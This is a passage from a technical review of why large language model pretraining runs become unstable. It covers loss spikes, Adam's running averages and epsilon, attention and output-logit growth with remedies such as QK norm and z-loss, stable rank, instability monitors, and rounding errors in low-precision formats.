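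The success of skipping batches is weaker evidence than it looks, because the engineers rewound the model and changed the data together. A proper comparison would also need a run that rewound to the same checkpoint and kept the data. Training of the K2-Horizon flagship comes close to such a comparison. Near step 199,500, its loss spiked repeatedly from one checkpoint but not after a longer rewind. The developers do not report trying different text from the same checkpoint, so it is unclear whether the spike also required particular text.

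Some of PaLM's spikes might also have subsided without help. To reproduce the instability, Molybog and colleagues at Meta trained a 546-billion-parameter model with different chips, code and data. The loss recovered from most spikes within about a dozen steps, although the engineers skipped batches for others. The replication also makes hardware faults an unlikely general explanation. A chip that briefly returned wrong numbers could cause a spike that replaying the same data would not reproduce, but there is little reason to expect such errors to produce similar loss curves at two companies.

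The way data and model state combine is easier to examine in small models. Chen and colleagues trained a model of 162 million parameters at a very high learning rate to provoke spikes, then looked for its worst prediction at the peak of one. The model had to complete the word "Commandery", and its loss was 610 nats, when a uniform guess over its vocabulary would have given a loss of 10.8. Replacing only the last token of the preceding text with a comma cut the loss to 12.7. So even during a spike, the model failed badly on some inputs and much less badly on others that were almost identical.

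Chen and colleagues also removed the spikes by ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest losses, but the model then learned less well. Adding trainable scaling factors to the normalization layers, which rescale each token's internal numbers, worked better. In five pairs of runs with matching random seeds, the fast spikes occurred in every run without the factors and in none with them. This suggests that the data could trigger a spike only in a model that was already susceptible. However, the learning rates were artificially high, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to larger models.

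### How developers skip batches now

Skipping has since become automatic in some runs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a small model with a fully auditable training run, which skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient norm before clipping exceeded 5. Only two batches triggered the rule, with norms of 5.78 at step 1,782 and 6.88 at step 43,737, so the run lost ten steps. After the initial phase, ordinary clipping at a norm of 1 affected 0.16% of steps. The paper attributes these isolated events to odd batches, such as ones with many repeated tokens, and reports no sign of instability in them.

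*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a gentler method for Ling, a mixture-of-experts model with about 300 billion parameters. When the loss spiked, the system skipped that update and scattered its data at random among later batches. If the spike continued, the system also lowered the learning rate for the affected step. Returning the data makes sense only if it is harmless at another time or alongside other data, as PaLM's replay suggested. The Ling developers report better training loss with this method, but they could not eliminate spikes, and wide ones sometimes pushed benchmark scores close to chance.

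In Chen and colleagues' small models, skipping batches only postponed the spikes. They skipped any batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored the optimizer to its state one or two steps earlier. Such a short rewind may leave a model nearly as vulnerable to spikes as before, whereas PaLM's engineers went back about 100 steps. Molybog and colleagues found that even with a rewind that long, skipping worked well only earlier in training, because spikes became more frequent as their run went on.

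### Curvature and the edge of stability

Curvature alone can make training unstable. Take a model with a single parameter w and a loss of ½λw², where λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so one step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η gives

w_new = w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Suppose λ is 100. With η = 0.01, the factor in brackets is 0 and the parameter reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 0.021, the factor is −1.1. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands 10% further away on the other side, so the loss grows by 21% per step. After 50 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as large. The loss diverges when η is above 2/λ, which is 0.02 here, and the learning rate in this example is only 5% above that limit.

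A real model has billions of parameters, and its loss curves by different amounts in different directions. If the loss were an exact parabola in each direction, training would diverge as soon as the largest curvature exceeded 2/η. Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that in neural networks trained with gradients computed from the full dataset, the largest curvature rises until it reaches about 2/η, then hovers there while the loss continues to fall unevenly. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Training can continue because the loss is not an exact parabola, so when the parameters start to oscillate, they can move into a region where the curvature is lower.

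*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* reports the same behaviour in a small transformer. Several of its largest curvatures were 5% to 14% above 2/η, yet training did not diverge, whereas an excess of 5% made training diverge in the one-parameter example. The transformer's stability seems to have depended on the curvature along the step the optimizer took, which was equal to 2/η.

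Language-model pretraining is harder to analyse because it uses small random batches and Adam. Cai, Huang and colleagues extended the definition to this setting in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (ICLR 2026), examining models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. In the October version of the paper, they give a maximum of 787 million and count a run as at the edge if a higher learning rate would make the parabola approximation diverge but hardly change the real training.

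Both versions report that the edge of stability is common but not universal. It disappears when the learning rate is small enough, for instance after decay, or when the batch size falls below a threshold that rises with the critical batch size (roughly, the size beyond which larger batches bring diminishing returns). Whatever the learning rate, the parabola approximation also fails because the loss curves downwards in some directions, where a parabola has no minimum. Cai and colleagues call this the edge of convexity and found it in every run.

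If PaLM trained in the same way, it may have spent much of its run near the edge of stability. This would help explain why large runs have so little margin for error, and why Meta's engineers could stabilize OPT-175B by lowering the learning rate. But this condition is common in ordinary training, so it cannot explain why the loss spiked at about twenty particular moments. A spike requires something to push the run well past the edge and keep it there for a while.

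### How Adam can overshoot

Adam could make the run unstable through v, its running average of squared gradients. When a parameter's gradients shrink, v shrinks too, and the effective step grows because Adam divides by √v. This can happen even if the curvature and the learning rate stay the same.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed this on the loss ½θ², whose curvature is always 1. Plain gradient descent is stable here at any learning rate below 2. With Adam and far smaller learning rates, the loss fell steadily and then spiked. The spike always began when the learning rate divided by √v reached about 38. Their theory predicts this value because averaging the gradients with β₁ = 0.9 multiplies the usual limit of 2 by (1 + 0.9)/(1 − 0.9), or 19.

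Crossing the limit would do little harm if v rose as soon as the gradients did. In one run by Bai and colleagues, with β₂ = 0.99, the limit was crossed at step 782 and the gradients began to grow, but v continued to fall because it still mostly reflected older, smaller gradients. The gradients did not grow enough to raise v until step 845, when the rise in v shortened the steps and let the loss recover. When Bai and colleagues lowered β₂ to 0.5 and β₁ to 0.6, v rose quickly enough to match the gradients, and the loss only oscillated.

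A single gradient after a long quiet period shows how much β₂ matters. Suppose that both of Adam's averages are close to zero when a gradient g arrives, and that β₁ = 0.9. Then m becomes 0.1g and v becomes (1 − β₂)g², so the parameter moves by

learning rate × 0.1 / √(1 − β₂)

The size of g cancels out, as long as g is much larger than ε, the tiny constant in Adam's denominator. The parameter moves by about 0.45 times the learning rate with β₂ = 0.95 and about 3.2 times with β₂ = 0.999. For comparison, a parameter whose gradients are pure noise typically moves by about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the new gradient persists, the update peaks at about 1.1 times the learning rate with β₂ = 0.95 and 6.6 times with β₂ = 0.999.

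Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in real transformers. In a model with about 10 million parameters, v had been shrinking in several parts before each of seven spikes. They then measured the curvature along the gradient, rescaled to reflect Adam's step sizes. All seven spikes coincided with periods when this rescaled curvature stayed above 2/η for three consecutive steps. When they trained a model with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, it spiked several times with β₂ = 0.999 and less often with lower values.

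That is good evidence for the mechanism in small models, but Bai and colleagues proved it only for a single parameter, and most of their curvature measurements used the full dataset at each step, which is infeasible in a large run. They also say that curvature and Adam's averages probably act together, and that they could not cleanly separate the two. Lowering β₂ does not fully prevent spikes. Molybog and colleagues used 0.95 in their 546-billion-parameter run, which still spiked many times.

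### When a whole layer wakes up

Molybog and colleagues' theory of their own run depends on Adam's ε, which they set to 10⁻⁸. Once the early layers of a large model have learned useful features, their gradients can become smaller than ε. Adam's denominator is then almost entirely ε, and the parameters nearly stop moving. If a steady gradient is a hundredth of ε, each step is only about 1% of the learning rate.

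Because these parameters hardly change and the batches are very large, the layer's gradient becomes nearly the same at every step, while the later layers continue to learn. Eventually a batch requires different features in the early layers, and their gradients jump above ε. Almost all of the layer's parameters then start moving at close to full speed at once. The loss rises, which makes the next gradients larger, a process Molybog and colleagues compare to a chain reaction. It ends when the gradients vary enough from step to step to cancel out in Adam's averages again.

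This would explain PaLM's replay. Skipping the batch avoids the event that starts the chain reaction, and the same batch does no harm to a model whose early layers are not in the vulnerable state. But Molybog and colleagues knew of Google's result when they developed the theory, so the replay is not an independent test of it.

Their measurements are better evidence. In the 546-billion-parameter model, four layers had gradient norms well below 10⁻⁸ before a spike, and the gradients of the early layers jumped one step before the loss did. Similarly, *SPAM* (2025) reports that in models of 60 and 70 million parameters, unusually large gradients typically appeared just before a bump in the loss. The analysis of K2-Horizon also found a warning in the gradient norm only during the last ten steps.

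Molybog and colleagues also compared four model sizes. The models with 7 and 30 billion parameters had no spikes, and none of their layers showed the update pattern linked to instability, in which most parameters move by a full step in one direction or the other. The 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the largest was much less stable. But the largest model also had more layers, a lower learning rate and a batch eight times as large as the 65-billion-parameter model's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

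When the gradient hardly changes, Adam moves each parameter by about the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient. Molybog and colleagues claim that in a model with billions of parameters, such an update is almost unrelated to the direction that lowers the loss. This step in their argument is doubtful. It is true if a few entries of the gradient are much larger than the rest, but if the entries follow a bell curve, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its signs is about 0.8, whatever the number of parameters. The layer could still overshoot by moving too far in roughly the right direction, but this would be closer to the explanation of Bai and colleagues.

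The theory also does not predict which spikes will subside. Molybog and colleagues compared a moment when the loss had recovered with one when it had stayed high, and the updates in the model's first layer looked much the same at both.

The two theories lead to opposite advice about ε. Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, or setting it to zero, so that the early layers never freeze. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 as the spike began, because a large ε limits how far any parameter can move. Both could be right, since lowering ε is meant to prevent the vulnerable state and raising it is meant to contain a spike under way. But a developer has to choose a value before a run starts, and nobody has compared the two remedies in a model of PaLM's size.

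### Can noisy data make a run diverge?

The replay test covered only particular batches, so it could not show whether PaLM's training data as a whole made spikes more likely. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested whether noisy data causes divergence in a large controlled study, *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*. They added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, repeating each setting with 20 random seeds. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps.

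No run on clean text diverged at any model size. Adding noise made some runs diverge, and which ones did depended largely on chance. Of four runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with 15% noise that differed only in their random seeds, two diverged, one spiked and recovered, and one remained stable. The seed changes the model's starting parameters, and small differences in the chips' arithmetic may add to its effect. With a 540-million-parameter model, no run diverged at 30% noise and every run did at 70%. Between those levels, the amount of noise affected how likely a run was to diverge but did not determine whether it did.

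Drawing the random tokens from a set of only five caused more divergences than drawing them from the whole vocabulary, but whether those five were common or rare in ordinary text made little difference. Inserting random tokens between real tokens was worse than overwriting real tokens with them. An earlier study had found no divergence from random tokens, possibly because it drew them from the full vocabulary.

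Larger models were more fragile, mainly because they had more layers. With the width fixed, a model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs when only 5% of its tokens were noise. Widening a ten-layer model to 3.4 billion parameters had much less effect. This fits reports of instability in very large models, which usually have more layers, but PaLM was about a hundred times the size of the largest model in the study.

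The study is therefore only indirect evidence about PaLM. Its noise was synthetic and mixed in throughout the text, and most settings used far more of it than a developer would knowingly accept. It also counted only lasting divergences, so it would have missed spikes that recovered, like most of those in Meta's large run. Its finding that data can change the odds of failure without determining which run fails does carry over to PaLM. Zhang, Garg and colleagues also found that attention logits were smaller in failures due to noise than in failures due to high learning rates, so the two may involve different mechanisms.

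### Which explanation fits PaLM

The explanation that best fits the evidence is that the spikes occurred when an ordinary batch was processed while the model or optimizer was in a vulnerable state. Adam's running averages plausibly contributed to that state, because a stale average can turn a sudden jump in the gradient into a harmful update. These averages change over many steps, which would explain why restarting 100 steps earlier with different data could help. The curvature of the loss also matters because it determines how large an update the model can tolerate. The data may also have contributed over a longer period. In smaller experiments, Molybog and colleagues found that training on fewer kinds of high-quality text could leave no layers with vanishing gradients, so the mix of text may affect how often the vulnerable state develops.

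One obstacle is that Google trained PaLM with a modified version of Adafactor rather than plain Adam. Like Adam, Adafactor divides by a running average of squared gradients. In PaLM's version, β₂ increased during training, which by the reasoning of Bai and colleagues should have made the average slower to respond. Molybog and colleagues left this feature out and saw much the same instability, so it was not necessary for spikes in their model, but it could still have contributed to PaLM's.

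An experiment could test whether the parameters or the optimizer's running averages cause a spike. Engineers would load a checkpoint from just before a reproducible spike, replace only the running averages with those from an earlier checkpoint, and replay the same batches. If the spike disappeared, the averages would be the cause; otherwise, the parameters would be more likely. In related early experiments, Molybog and colleagues lowered ε or reset the optimizer whenever the telltale pattern of updates began to form. This stopped the pattern, but they do not report whether it prevented spikes in a large model.

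Without such an experiment, PaLM's replay does not show which part of the state was responsible. Overly large attention logits or accumulated rounding errors in the parameters would also have depended on the checkpoint and could have produced the same result.

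## Reproducing the failures of large models in small ones

Few researchers can afford to retrain a model of PaLM's size to find out why it became unstable. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers at unusually high learning rates and reproduced two failures that developers had reported in very large models. The remedies used in the large models also worked in the small ones.

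### A high learning rate in place of a large model

Without safeguards, larger models diverge at lower learning rates, so a rate that suits a small model can be too high for a large one. Wortsman and colleagues therefore kept the model small and raised the rate until training failed.

They trained each model for 100,000 steps on batches of about 131,000 tokens, or 13 billion tokens in all. They repeated the run at seven peak learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. (The K2-Horizon flagship peaked at 0.00014.) To summarize the results for one model size, they defined learning-rate sensitivity:

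sensitivity = average over η of [ min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ* ]

Here ℓ(η) is the final loss on held-out text at learning rate η, ℓ₀ is the loss before training, and ℓ* is the best final loss at any of the seven rates. The minimum caps the contribution of a run whose loss explodes. If the best loss is 3.0, six runs reach it, and one diverges past its starting loss of 10.4, the sensitivity is 7.4 / 7, or about 1.06 nats. A low value means that the developer can misjudge the learning rate badly and still get nearly the best result. A model that learned nothing at any rate would also score zero, so a low value doesn't show that the model is good.

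### When attention logits grow

In attention, the model computes a query vector q and a key vector k for each token. The attention logit for how much token i draws on token j is

z_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each vector. The softmax turns these logits into weights that add up to 1. Because each logit is a product of a query and a key, doubling the length of both makes it four times as large.

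This can change the attention weights drastically. Suppose a token attends to 1,000 others, and one of them has a logit 5 higher than the rest, which are all equal. It gets 13% of the weight. If the queries and keys double in length, the gap becomes 20 and its weight becomes 99.9998%. This is also hard to correct through training, because the gradient that reaches the logit through the softmax contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the token's weight, and this factor is now about 0.000002.

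Dehghani and colleagues saw attention logits grow in an image model with 22 billion parameters. Wortsman and colleagues later saw the same growth in much smaller language models at high learning rates. The logits grew because the queries and keys got longer, not because they pointed in more similar directions. The logits also grew when Wortsman and colleagues replaced the softmax with another function, so the softmax was not the cause.

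They also tested whether large logits do damage by themselves. In a model with 10 million parameters, they forced the largest attention logit to a chosen value. The loss began to get worse at around 1,000. At 10,000, the model did worse than one without attention, which predicts each token only from the one before it.

The remedy, query-key normalization or QK norm, rescales every query and key before the model multiplies them:

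LN(x) = α · (x − mean(x)) / √(variance(x) + ε)

z_ij = LN(q_i) · LN(k_j) / √d

The scale α is a set of trainable parameters, and ε has the same purpose as in Adam. If α is 1, each normalized vector has length at most √d, so no logit can exceed √d. With 128 entries per vector, this limit is about 11, far below the values that caused instability. Training can raise the limit by increasing α, but growth in the original queries and keys no longer affects it.

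With QK norm, Wortsman and colleagues could train a model of 1.2 billion parameters at a learning rate of 0.3. Larger models were still more sensitive to the learning rate. A longer warmup reduced this sensitivity, especially in the larger models. Adding layers increased the sensitivity faster than widening them did, and Zhang, Garg and colleagues later found the same pattern for noisy data.

### When output logits drift

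The other failure affects the output logits, the raw scores the model assigns to each possible next token. Each logit is the dot product of the model's final internal vector h and a vector for that token, called its output embedding. If every output logit rises or falls by the same amount, the probabilities and the loss stay the same, so the ordinary loss does nothing to keep the logits near zero.

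Plain gradient descent would not change the average logit through the embeddings, because the gradients across the vocabulary add up to zero. Adam upsets this balance by dividing each gradient by its own running average. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, and the correct one has a probability of 0.1 and the others 0.45 each. The gradients for the three logits are −0.9, 0.45 and 0.45. If Adam scaled them all to the same size, they would become −1, 1 and 1, and a step in the opposite direction would lower the average logit. Real updates are less extreme, but Chen and colleagues note that the running averages differ greatly between common and rare tokens, so the updates need not cancel out. Small imbalances can add up over thousands of steps.

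Wortsman and colleagues reproduced this drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters. At a learning rate of 0.1, its output logits became very negative towards the end of training. The remedy came from PaLM's developers, who had added a penalty called z-loss:

loss = −ln p + λ (ln Z)², with Z = Σ_j exp(z_j) and λ = 0.0001

Z is the sum in the softmax's denominator. Adding c to every logit adds c to ln Z, so the z-loss penalty pulls the average logit toward a particular value. If ln Z starts at zero, a drift of 10 adds 0.01 nats to the loss and a drift of 100 adds 1 nat. In experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the drift caused problems at every size in models trained without weight decay (the slight shrinking of parameters in AdamW), and z-loss resolved them.

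Later results are less favourable to z-loss. In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) repeated the experiment with five model sizes, the same seven learning rates and several remedies. Soft-capping, which Google used in Gemma 2, replaces each logit z with 30 · tanh(z / 30), keeping it between −30 and 30. Their own method, μ-centering, subtracts the average output embedding from every output embedding after each step. A milder version, μ-loss, only penalizes the average embedding's squared length. The table gives the learning-rate sensitivity they measured in models with separate input and output embeddings.

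| Parameters | No remedy | Weight decay | z-loss | Soft-capping | μ-loss | μ-centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16M | 0.306 | 0.211 | 0.054 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| 29M | 0.391 | 0.381 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.029 |
| 57M | 0.508 | 0.102 | 0.235 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
| 109M | 0.344 | 0.231 | 0.118 | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.051 |
| 221M | 0.412 | 0.253 | 0.109 | 0.073 | 0.056 | 0.061 |

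Some runs with z-loss still diverged at high learning rates. Z-loss does not restrain a single logit that becomes very negative, because such a logit adds almost nothing to Z. The small differences between the last three columns mean little, since chance partly determines which runs diverge.

A drift that has no effect on the probabilities in exact arithmetic can still ruin a run because of rounding. Stollenwerk and colleagues give the example of eleven output logits, one at 128.5 and ten at 128. The first token should have a probability of 14.2%. But BF16 values between 128 and 256 are a whole unit apart, so 128.5 is rounded to 128 and the probability falls to 9.1%. Near zero, BF16 could easily represent a difference of 0.5.

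Chen and colleagues tested this explanation in models with 28 million parameters, which they trained for about 28 times as long as the Chinchilla rule prescribes. The output logits grew in every run that used AdamW for the output layer. The run with the least precise output layer diverged first, and one with mixed precision diverged later. A run with an FP32 output layer remained stable even though its logits also grew, so logit growth alone was not enough to cause divergence.

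They also trained the output layer with gradient descent and momentum, which averages past gradients but does not rescale them individually. This kept the logits nearly flat. In models with 404 million parameters, training was stable even at the highest learning rate. At that rate, all the versions with a specially tuned AdamW output layer failed, including those with z-loss or μ-centering. These runs used 96 billion tokens, about seven times as many as those of Stollenwerk and colleagues, so a remedy that seems sufficient in a short run may fail in a long one.

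### Predicting failure in a larger model

Besides testing remedies, developers can use small models to try to predict whether a large run will fail. Wortsman and colleagues tried this with attention logits. In their small models without QK norm, every run with an attention logit above 10,000 had diverged. They fitted a curve relating the largest logit, measured at step 2,000, to model size. For a learning rate of 0.01, the curve passed 10,000 at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the predicted value.

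This is good evidence that attention logits grow along a regular trend. But it is a single prediction about a mechanism the researchers already understood, at a learning rate about 70 times the K2-Horizon flagship's peak learning rate.

They also used trends to look for a less familiar problem. The typical gradient shrank as their models grew, and in the largest model at the highest learning rate it was about as small as Adam's ε of 10⁻⁸, which made the updates too small. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of the 4.8-billion-parameter model, and raising it to 10⁻⁶ made the run diverge. This supports Molybog and colleagues' advice to set ε very low from the start.

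However, the method has a large gap, because Wortsman and colleagues studied slow divergence rather than the fast spikes that occurred in PaLM's training. *Research on Loss Spikes*, a short set of online research notes, even calls their paper "not relevant to loss spikes". A test that only raises the learning rate could also miss failures caused by noisy data, which may involve a different mechanism.

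Short runs can also miss failures that take a long time to develop. Wortsman and colleagues found that halving or doubling the number of steps hardly changed learning-rate sensitivity, which seems to conflict with the late divergences that Chen and colleagues saw. The results probably differ because Wortsman and colleagues used z-loss and weight decay by default, and both restrain drift in the output logits. Chen and colleagues used neither in their main runs and found that the logits grew more in longer runs.

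Trials of large models can be misleading too. *Marin 32B Spike Fixing* (2025) describes a case from Marin, an open-source project. Trials of models with 22 and 70 billion parameters had gone smoothly, so the developers left QK norm out of their 32-billion-parameter run. The loss spiked repeatedly. At first it recovered each time, and they carried on. Tighter gradient clipping and skipping unusual steps made little difference.

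The loss then spiked and did not return to its earlier level. The developers tried skipping the step that caused the spike and using an optimizer called Muon, but neither fixed the problem. Finally, they added QK norm to the partly trained model, kept the optimizer's running averages, and warmed up the learning rate again. The loss caught up after about 6.5 billion tokens, or roughly 200 steps, and settled slightly lower than before.

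The repair fits what Wortsman and colleagues found in small models, although the developers never established what caused the bad spike. The trials that ran smoothly are more worrying, because one of them used a model more than twice as large as the main run's. The main run's batches, at about 34 million tokens, were several times as large as those of the project's other test models, but the developers do not identify this as the cause. Even so, a developer relying on the experiments with high learning rates would have included QK norm from the start.

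### Falling stable rank before a collapse

Ren, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MSign*, looked for warning signs in the weight matrices themselves. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions. These factors are its singular values, s₁, s₂ and so on, with the largest first. The stable rank measures how evenly the matrix spreads its stretching:

stable rank = (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …) / s₁²

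A matrix with 100 equal singular values has a stable rank of 100. If one value is far larger than the rest, the stable rank is close to 1. When the overall size of the matrix stays the same, a lower stable rank means a larger maximum stretch. For example, a fall from 100 to 4 makes the maximum stretch five times as large.

A strong stretch is most dangerous when consecutive layers stretch in the same direction, because their effects then multiply. Ren and colleagues proved that the combined stretch of L layers is at least (aM)^L / a, where M is the smallest of the layers' maximum stretches and a is the minimum alignment between neighbouring layers, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a 24-layer model, (aM)^L is 0.08 if aM is 0.9, and about 17,000 if aM is 1.5. The gradients grow in the same way under further assumptions about how they line up.

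A model with 5 million parameters and 24 layers showed this pattern. Around step 20,000, the stable rank fell sharply, neighbouring layers became more aligned, and the gradients began to grow. The run collapsed around step 30,000.

Ren and colleagues' remedy, MSign, makes the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix equal every 100 steps. It splits the matrix W into U S Vᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and replaces it with c · U Vᵀ, where the factor c keeps the overall size of the matrix unchanged. They tested it on four models that failed with AdamW alone. The 5-million-parameter model failed after about 30,000 steps, the 40-million model after about 50,000, the 1-billion model after about 2,000, and a 3-billion MoE after about 3,000. All four trained stably with MSign. It slowed training of the three larger models by between 5% and 7%, far more than the number of extra operations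 would suggest, mainly because it interrupted the chips' normal work.

Ren and colleagues found that in their two smallest models, correcting only the attention matrices prevented the collapse, but correcting only the feed-forward matrices did not. The 5-million-parameter model did better when both were corrected, reaching a perplexity of 103 instead of 119. Applying the correction every 10,000 steps was enough to avoid collapse, though training was less steady.

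These interventions are stronger evidence than the warning signs alone, but they do not show that low stable rank was the only cause, because MSign changes every singular value and may help in other ways. Ren and colleagues claim only that their mechanism is sufficient to cause failure, and they say other failures may work differently. Their explanation of why the stable rank keeps falling also depends on strong assumptions about a simplified linear layer.

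The two largest tests are less like long pretraining runs than their size suggests. Both models failed within about 200 million tokens, around or soon after the end of the 2,000-step warmup, at a learning rate of 0.001. This looks more like a learning rate that was too high from the start than a fault that develops late in a long run. Ren and colleagues also compared MSign with AdamW but not with QK norm, so it is unclear what MSign would add for a developer who already normalizes queries and keys.

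### Monitors that detected injected faults

A monitor is most useful if it gives a warning while the loss still looks normal. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built two monitors, one for attention and one for the router, and tested them in an MoE with 8 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active per token.

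The largest attention logit is an obvious quantity to monitor, and Moonshot AI limited it in Kimi K2 with a method called QK-Clip. Many developers compute attention with FlashAttention, software that never stores the full table of logits, so they have to change the software or repeat part of the calculation to find the largest one. Huang and colleagues instead compared the query and key weights with those from 500 steps earlier.

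They had a specific fault in mind. Qiu and Yao had shown in 2025 that low-precision arithmetic in FlashAttention's backward pass can produce errors that lean in a consistent direction. Such errors add up in proportion to the number of samples, n, while unbiased errors grow only with √n. Over time, the recent changes in the weights should therefore concentrate in a few directions. To measure this, Huang and colleagues calculated an effective number of directions:

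exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i), with p_i = s_i² / Σ_j s_j²

The s_i are the singular values of the change. If the change is spread evenly over 50 directions, the result is 50, and it falls towards 1 as the change concentrates in one direction.

They then injected the fault by cutting the fraction bits of two inputs to the backward pass to two, one or zero. With zero fraction bits, the loss began to rise around step 19,000. At step 15,000, the loss and gradient norm were still falling and test accuracy was still improving, but the stable rank of the recent weight changes was only 51% of its value in a healthy run. The stable rank of the weights themselves was still at 96%, so a monitor that tracked only the weights would have given little warning.

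In milder cases, the signal was clearer when Huang and colleagues looked at how the updates changed the product of the query and key matrices, which determines the attention logits, rather than each matrix separately. With one fraction bit left, the loss began to rise around step 36,000. At step 35,000, the effective number of directions was 26% lower than in the healthy run for the product and 17% lower for the separate matrices. With two bits left, the gaps were 10% and 3.5%.

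For the router, they measured the entropy of the probabilities it gives to the experts:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

With 128 experts, the router's entropy H is 4.85 when every expert gets the same probability and zero when one expert gets all of it. Without the extra loss that balances the work among experts, the entropy fell earlier and further at higher learning rates. With the balancing loss, it often recovered, but it stayed low at a learning rate of 0.05. Small batches also kept the entropy lower, most clearly at high learning rates.

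The two monitors responded to different problems, so a developer who saw only one of them change would have a good idea of where to look. At step 15,000 of the run with the worst attention fault, the attention measure, which is the effective number of directions for the query-key product, was about 13% lower than in the healthy run, while the router's entropy differed by less than 0.6%. When Huang and colleagues removed the balancing loss at two low learning rates, the router's entropy changed by about 16% and the attention measure by less than 2%.

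The new monitors gave several thousand steps of warning, compared with about ten from the gradient norm for K2-Horizon's spikes. But the comparison is biased towards the new monitors, because the injected fault acted at every step and did its damage gradually. A sudden spike may not give such early warning.

Raising an alarm is also harder without a healthy run for comparison. Huang and colleagues had one that was identical except for the fault, but the developer of a frontier model would not. A fixed threshold could not easily replace that comparison, because the router's average entropy in released models ranged from about 49% of its maximum in DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 94% in GPT-OSS-120B. The size of the attention signal is also hard to interpret, since a 13% gap came 4,000 steps before the loss rose in one run and a 26% gap came 1,000 steps before it in another.

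Above all, Huang and colleagues knew where the fault was. They chose the attention monitor to match an error that Qiu and Yao had already explained, and they describe their version of that error as a controlled stress test. An unknown fault might affect both monitors or neither. A harder test would apply the monitors to saved checkpoints from a run that failed for unknown reasons, such as the K2-Horizon flagship near step 199,500. That run saved checkpoints often enough for the attention monitor, which needs them only every 500 steps.

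## Rounding errors that destabilise training

The fault that Huang and colleagues injected into attention exaggerated a rounding error that occurs in ordinary training. Computers round the result of almost every operation, and the errors do the most harm when they are consistently in the same direction. Since 2025, researchers have traced several training failures, mostly in small models, to such errors.

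### Why a small bias does more harm than large random errors

Over n steps, the total random error grows with √n and the total bias grows with n, so even a small bias eventually dominates. Suppose each step of a calculation adds a random error with a typical size of 1 and a bias of 0.01. After 10,000 steps, each totals about 100. After a million steps, the random errors total about 1,000 and the bias totals 10,000.

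Rounding to the nearest value is usually unbiased, but repeated addition can make it biased. Suppose a computer repeatedly adds 1 in FP16, which can represent every whole number up to 2,048 but only the even ones from there to 4,096. When the sum reaches 2,048, adding 1 gives 2,049, which is halfway between 2,048 and 2,050. The standard rule for ties picks the value whose last bit is zero, which is 2,048, so the sum stops growing. After 10,000 additions, it is about a fifth of what it should be. In BF16, the sum stops at 256.

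Each lost addition is small compared with the total, but the errors all go in the same direction. Stochastic rounding avoids this by rounding up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. In FP16, 2,049 would become 2,048 half the time and 2,050 the other half. A single error could then be as large as 7 instead of 1, but the final sum would typically be within about 160 of 10,000. A more common precaution is to multiply numbers in a small format but keep the running sum in FP32, where adding 1 works up to about 16.8 million.

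An unconfirmed story attributes early trouble in GPT-4's training to a bug of this kind. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, repeated it in notes from May 2026 without naming his source. OpenAI's system supposedly used FP16 in operations such as all-reduce, in which the chips add up their gradients and each receive the total. This is plausible, because rounding can erase small contributions to a large total. But real gradients have mixed signs, so the sum would not have stalled as cleanly as in the example. OpenAI's staff have publicly discussed a different software bug, which they found during GPT-4.5's training.

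### Eight-bit formats that share a scale

Eight-bit formats cover a much narrower range than BF16. Microscaling formats, which Nvidia supports in its Blackwell chips, compensate by giving each block of 32 numbers a shared scale:

X = 2^(⌊log₂ m⌋ − e)

Here m is the largest absolute value in the block, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number, and e is the exponent of the largest value the small format can represent (8 for E4M3). The system divides each number by X, rounds it to the small format, and restores the scale after the arithmetic.

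For *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute trained nearly 1,000 language models to test these formats. The models had about 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 300 million to 35 billion tokens. The researchers compared two 8-bit and two 6-bit formats with BF16, using the smaller formats for weights and activations in both the forward and backward passes.

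The BF16 runs all converged. Anand and Su (2025) report, in a summary of the same title on the institute's website, that every combination of the small formats eventually became unstable. The failures occurred mainly in larger models trained for longer. The loss jumped suddenly and did not recover, but the gradient norm had usually been growing for some time beforehand. This suggests an error that built up gradually, unlike the sudden K2-Horizon spikes.

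The largest of these runs used about 1/40,000 of the compute of the K2-Horizon flagship. Yet some developers have trained much larger models in 8-bit formats, partly by keeping sensitive calculations in higher precision. Su and colleagues note that Cohere kept attention in higher precision when training its Command A model.

### How a block of weights loses its differences

To find the source of the error, Su and colleagues used a simpler network without attention. They trained it twice with the same starting parameters and data, once in FP32 and once in a microscaling format. The main source of bias they found was in layer normalization, whose trainable scaling factors tend to cluster close to 1.

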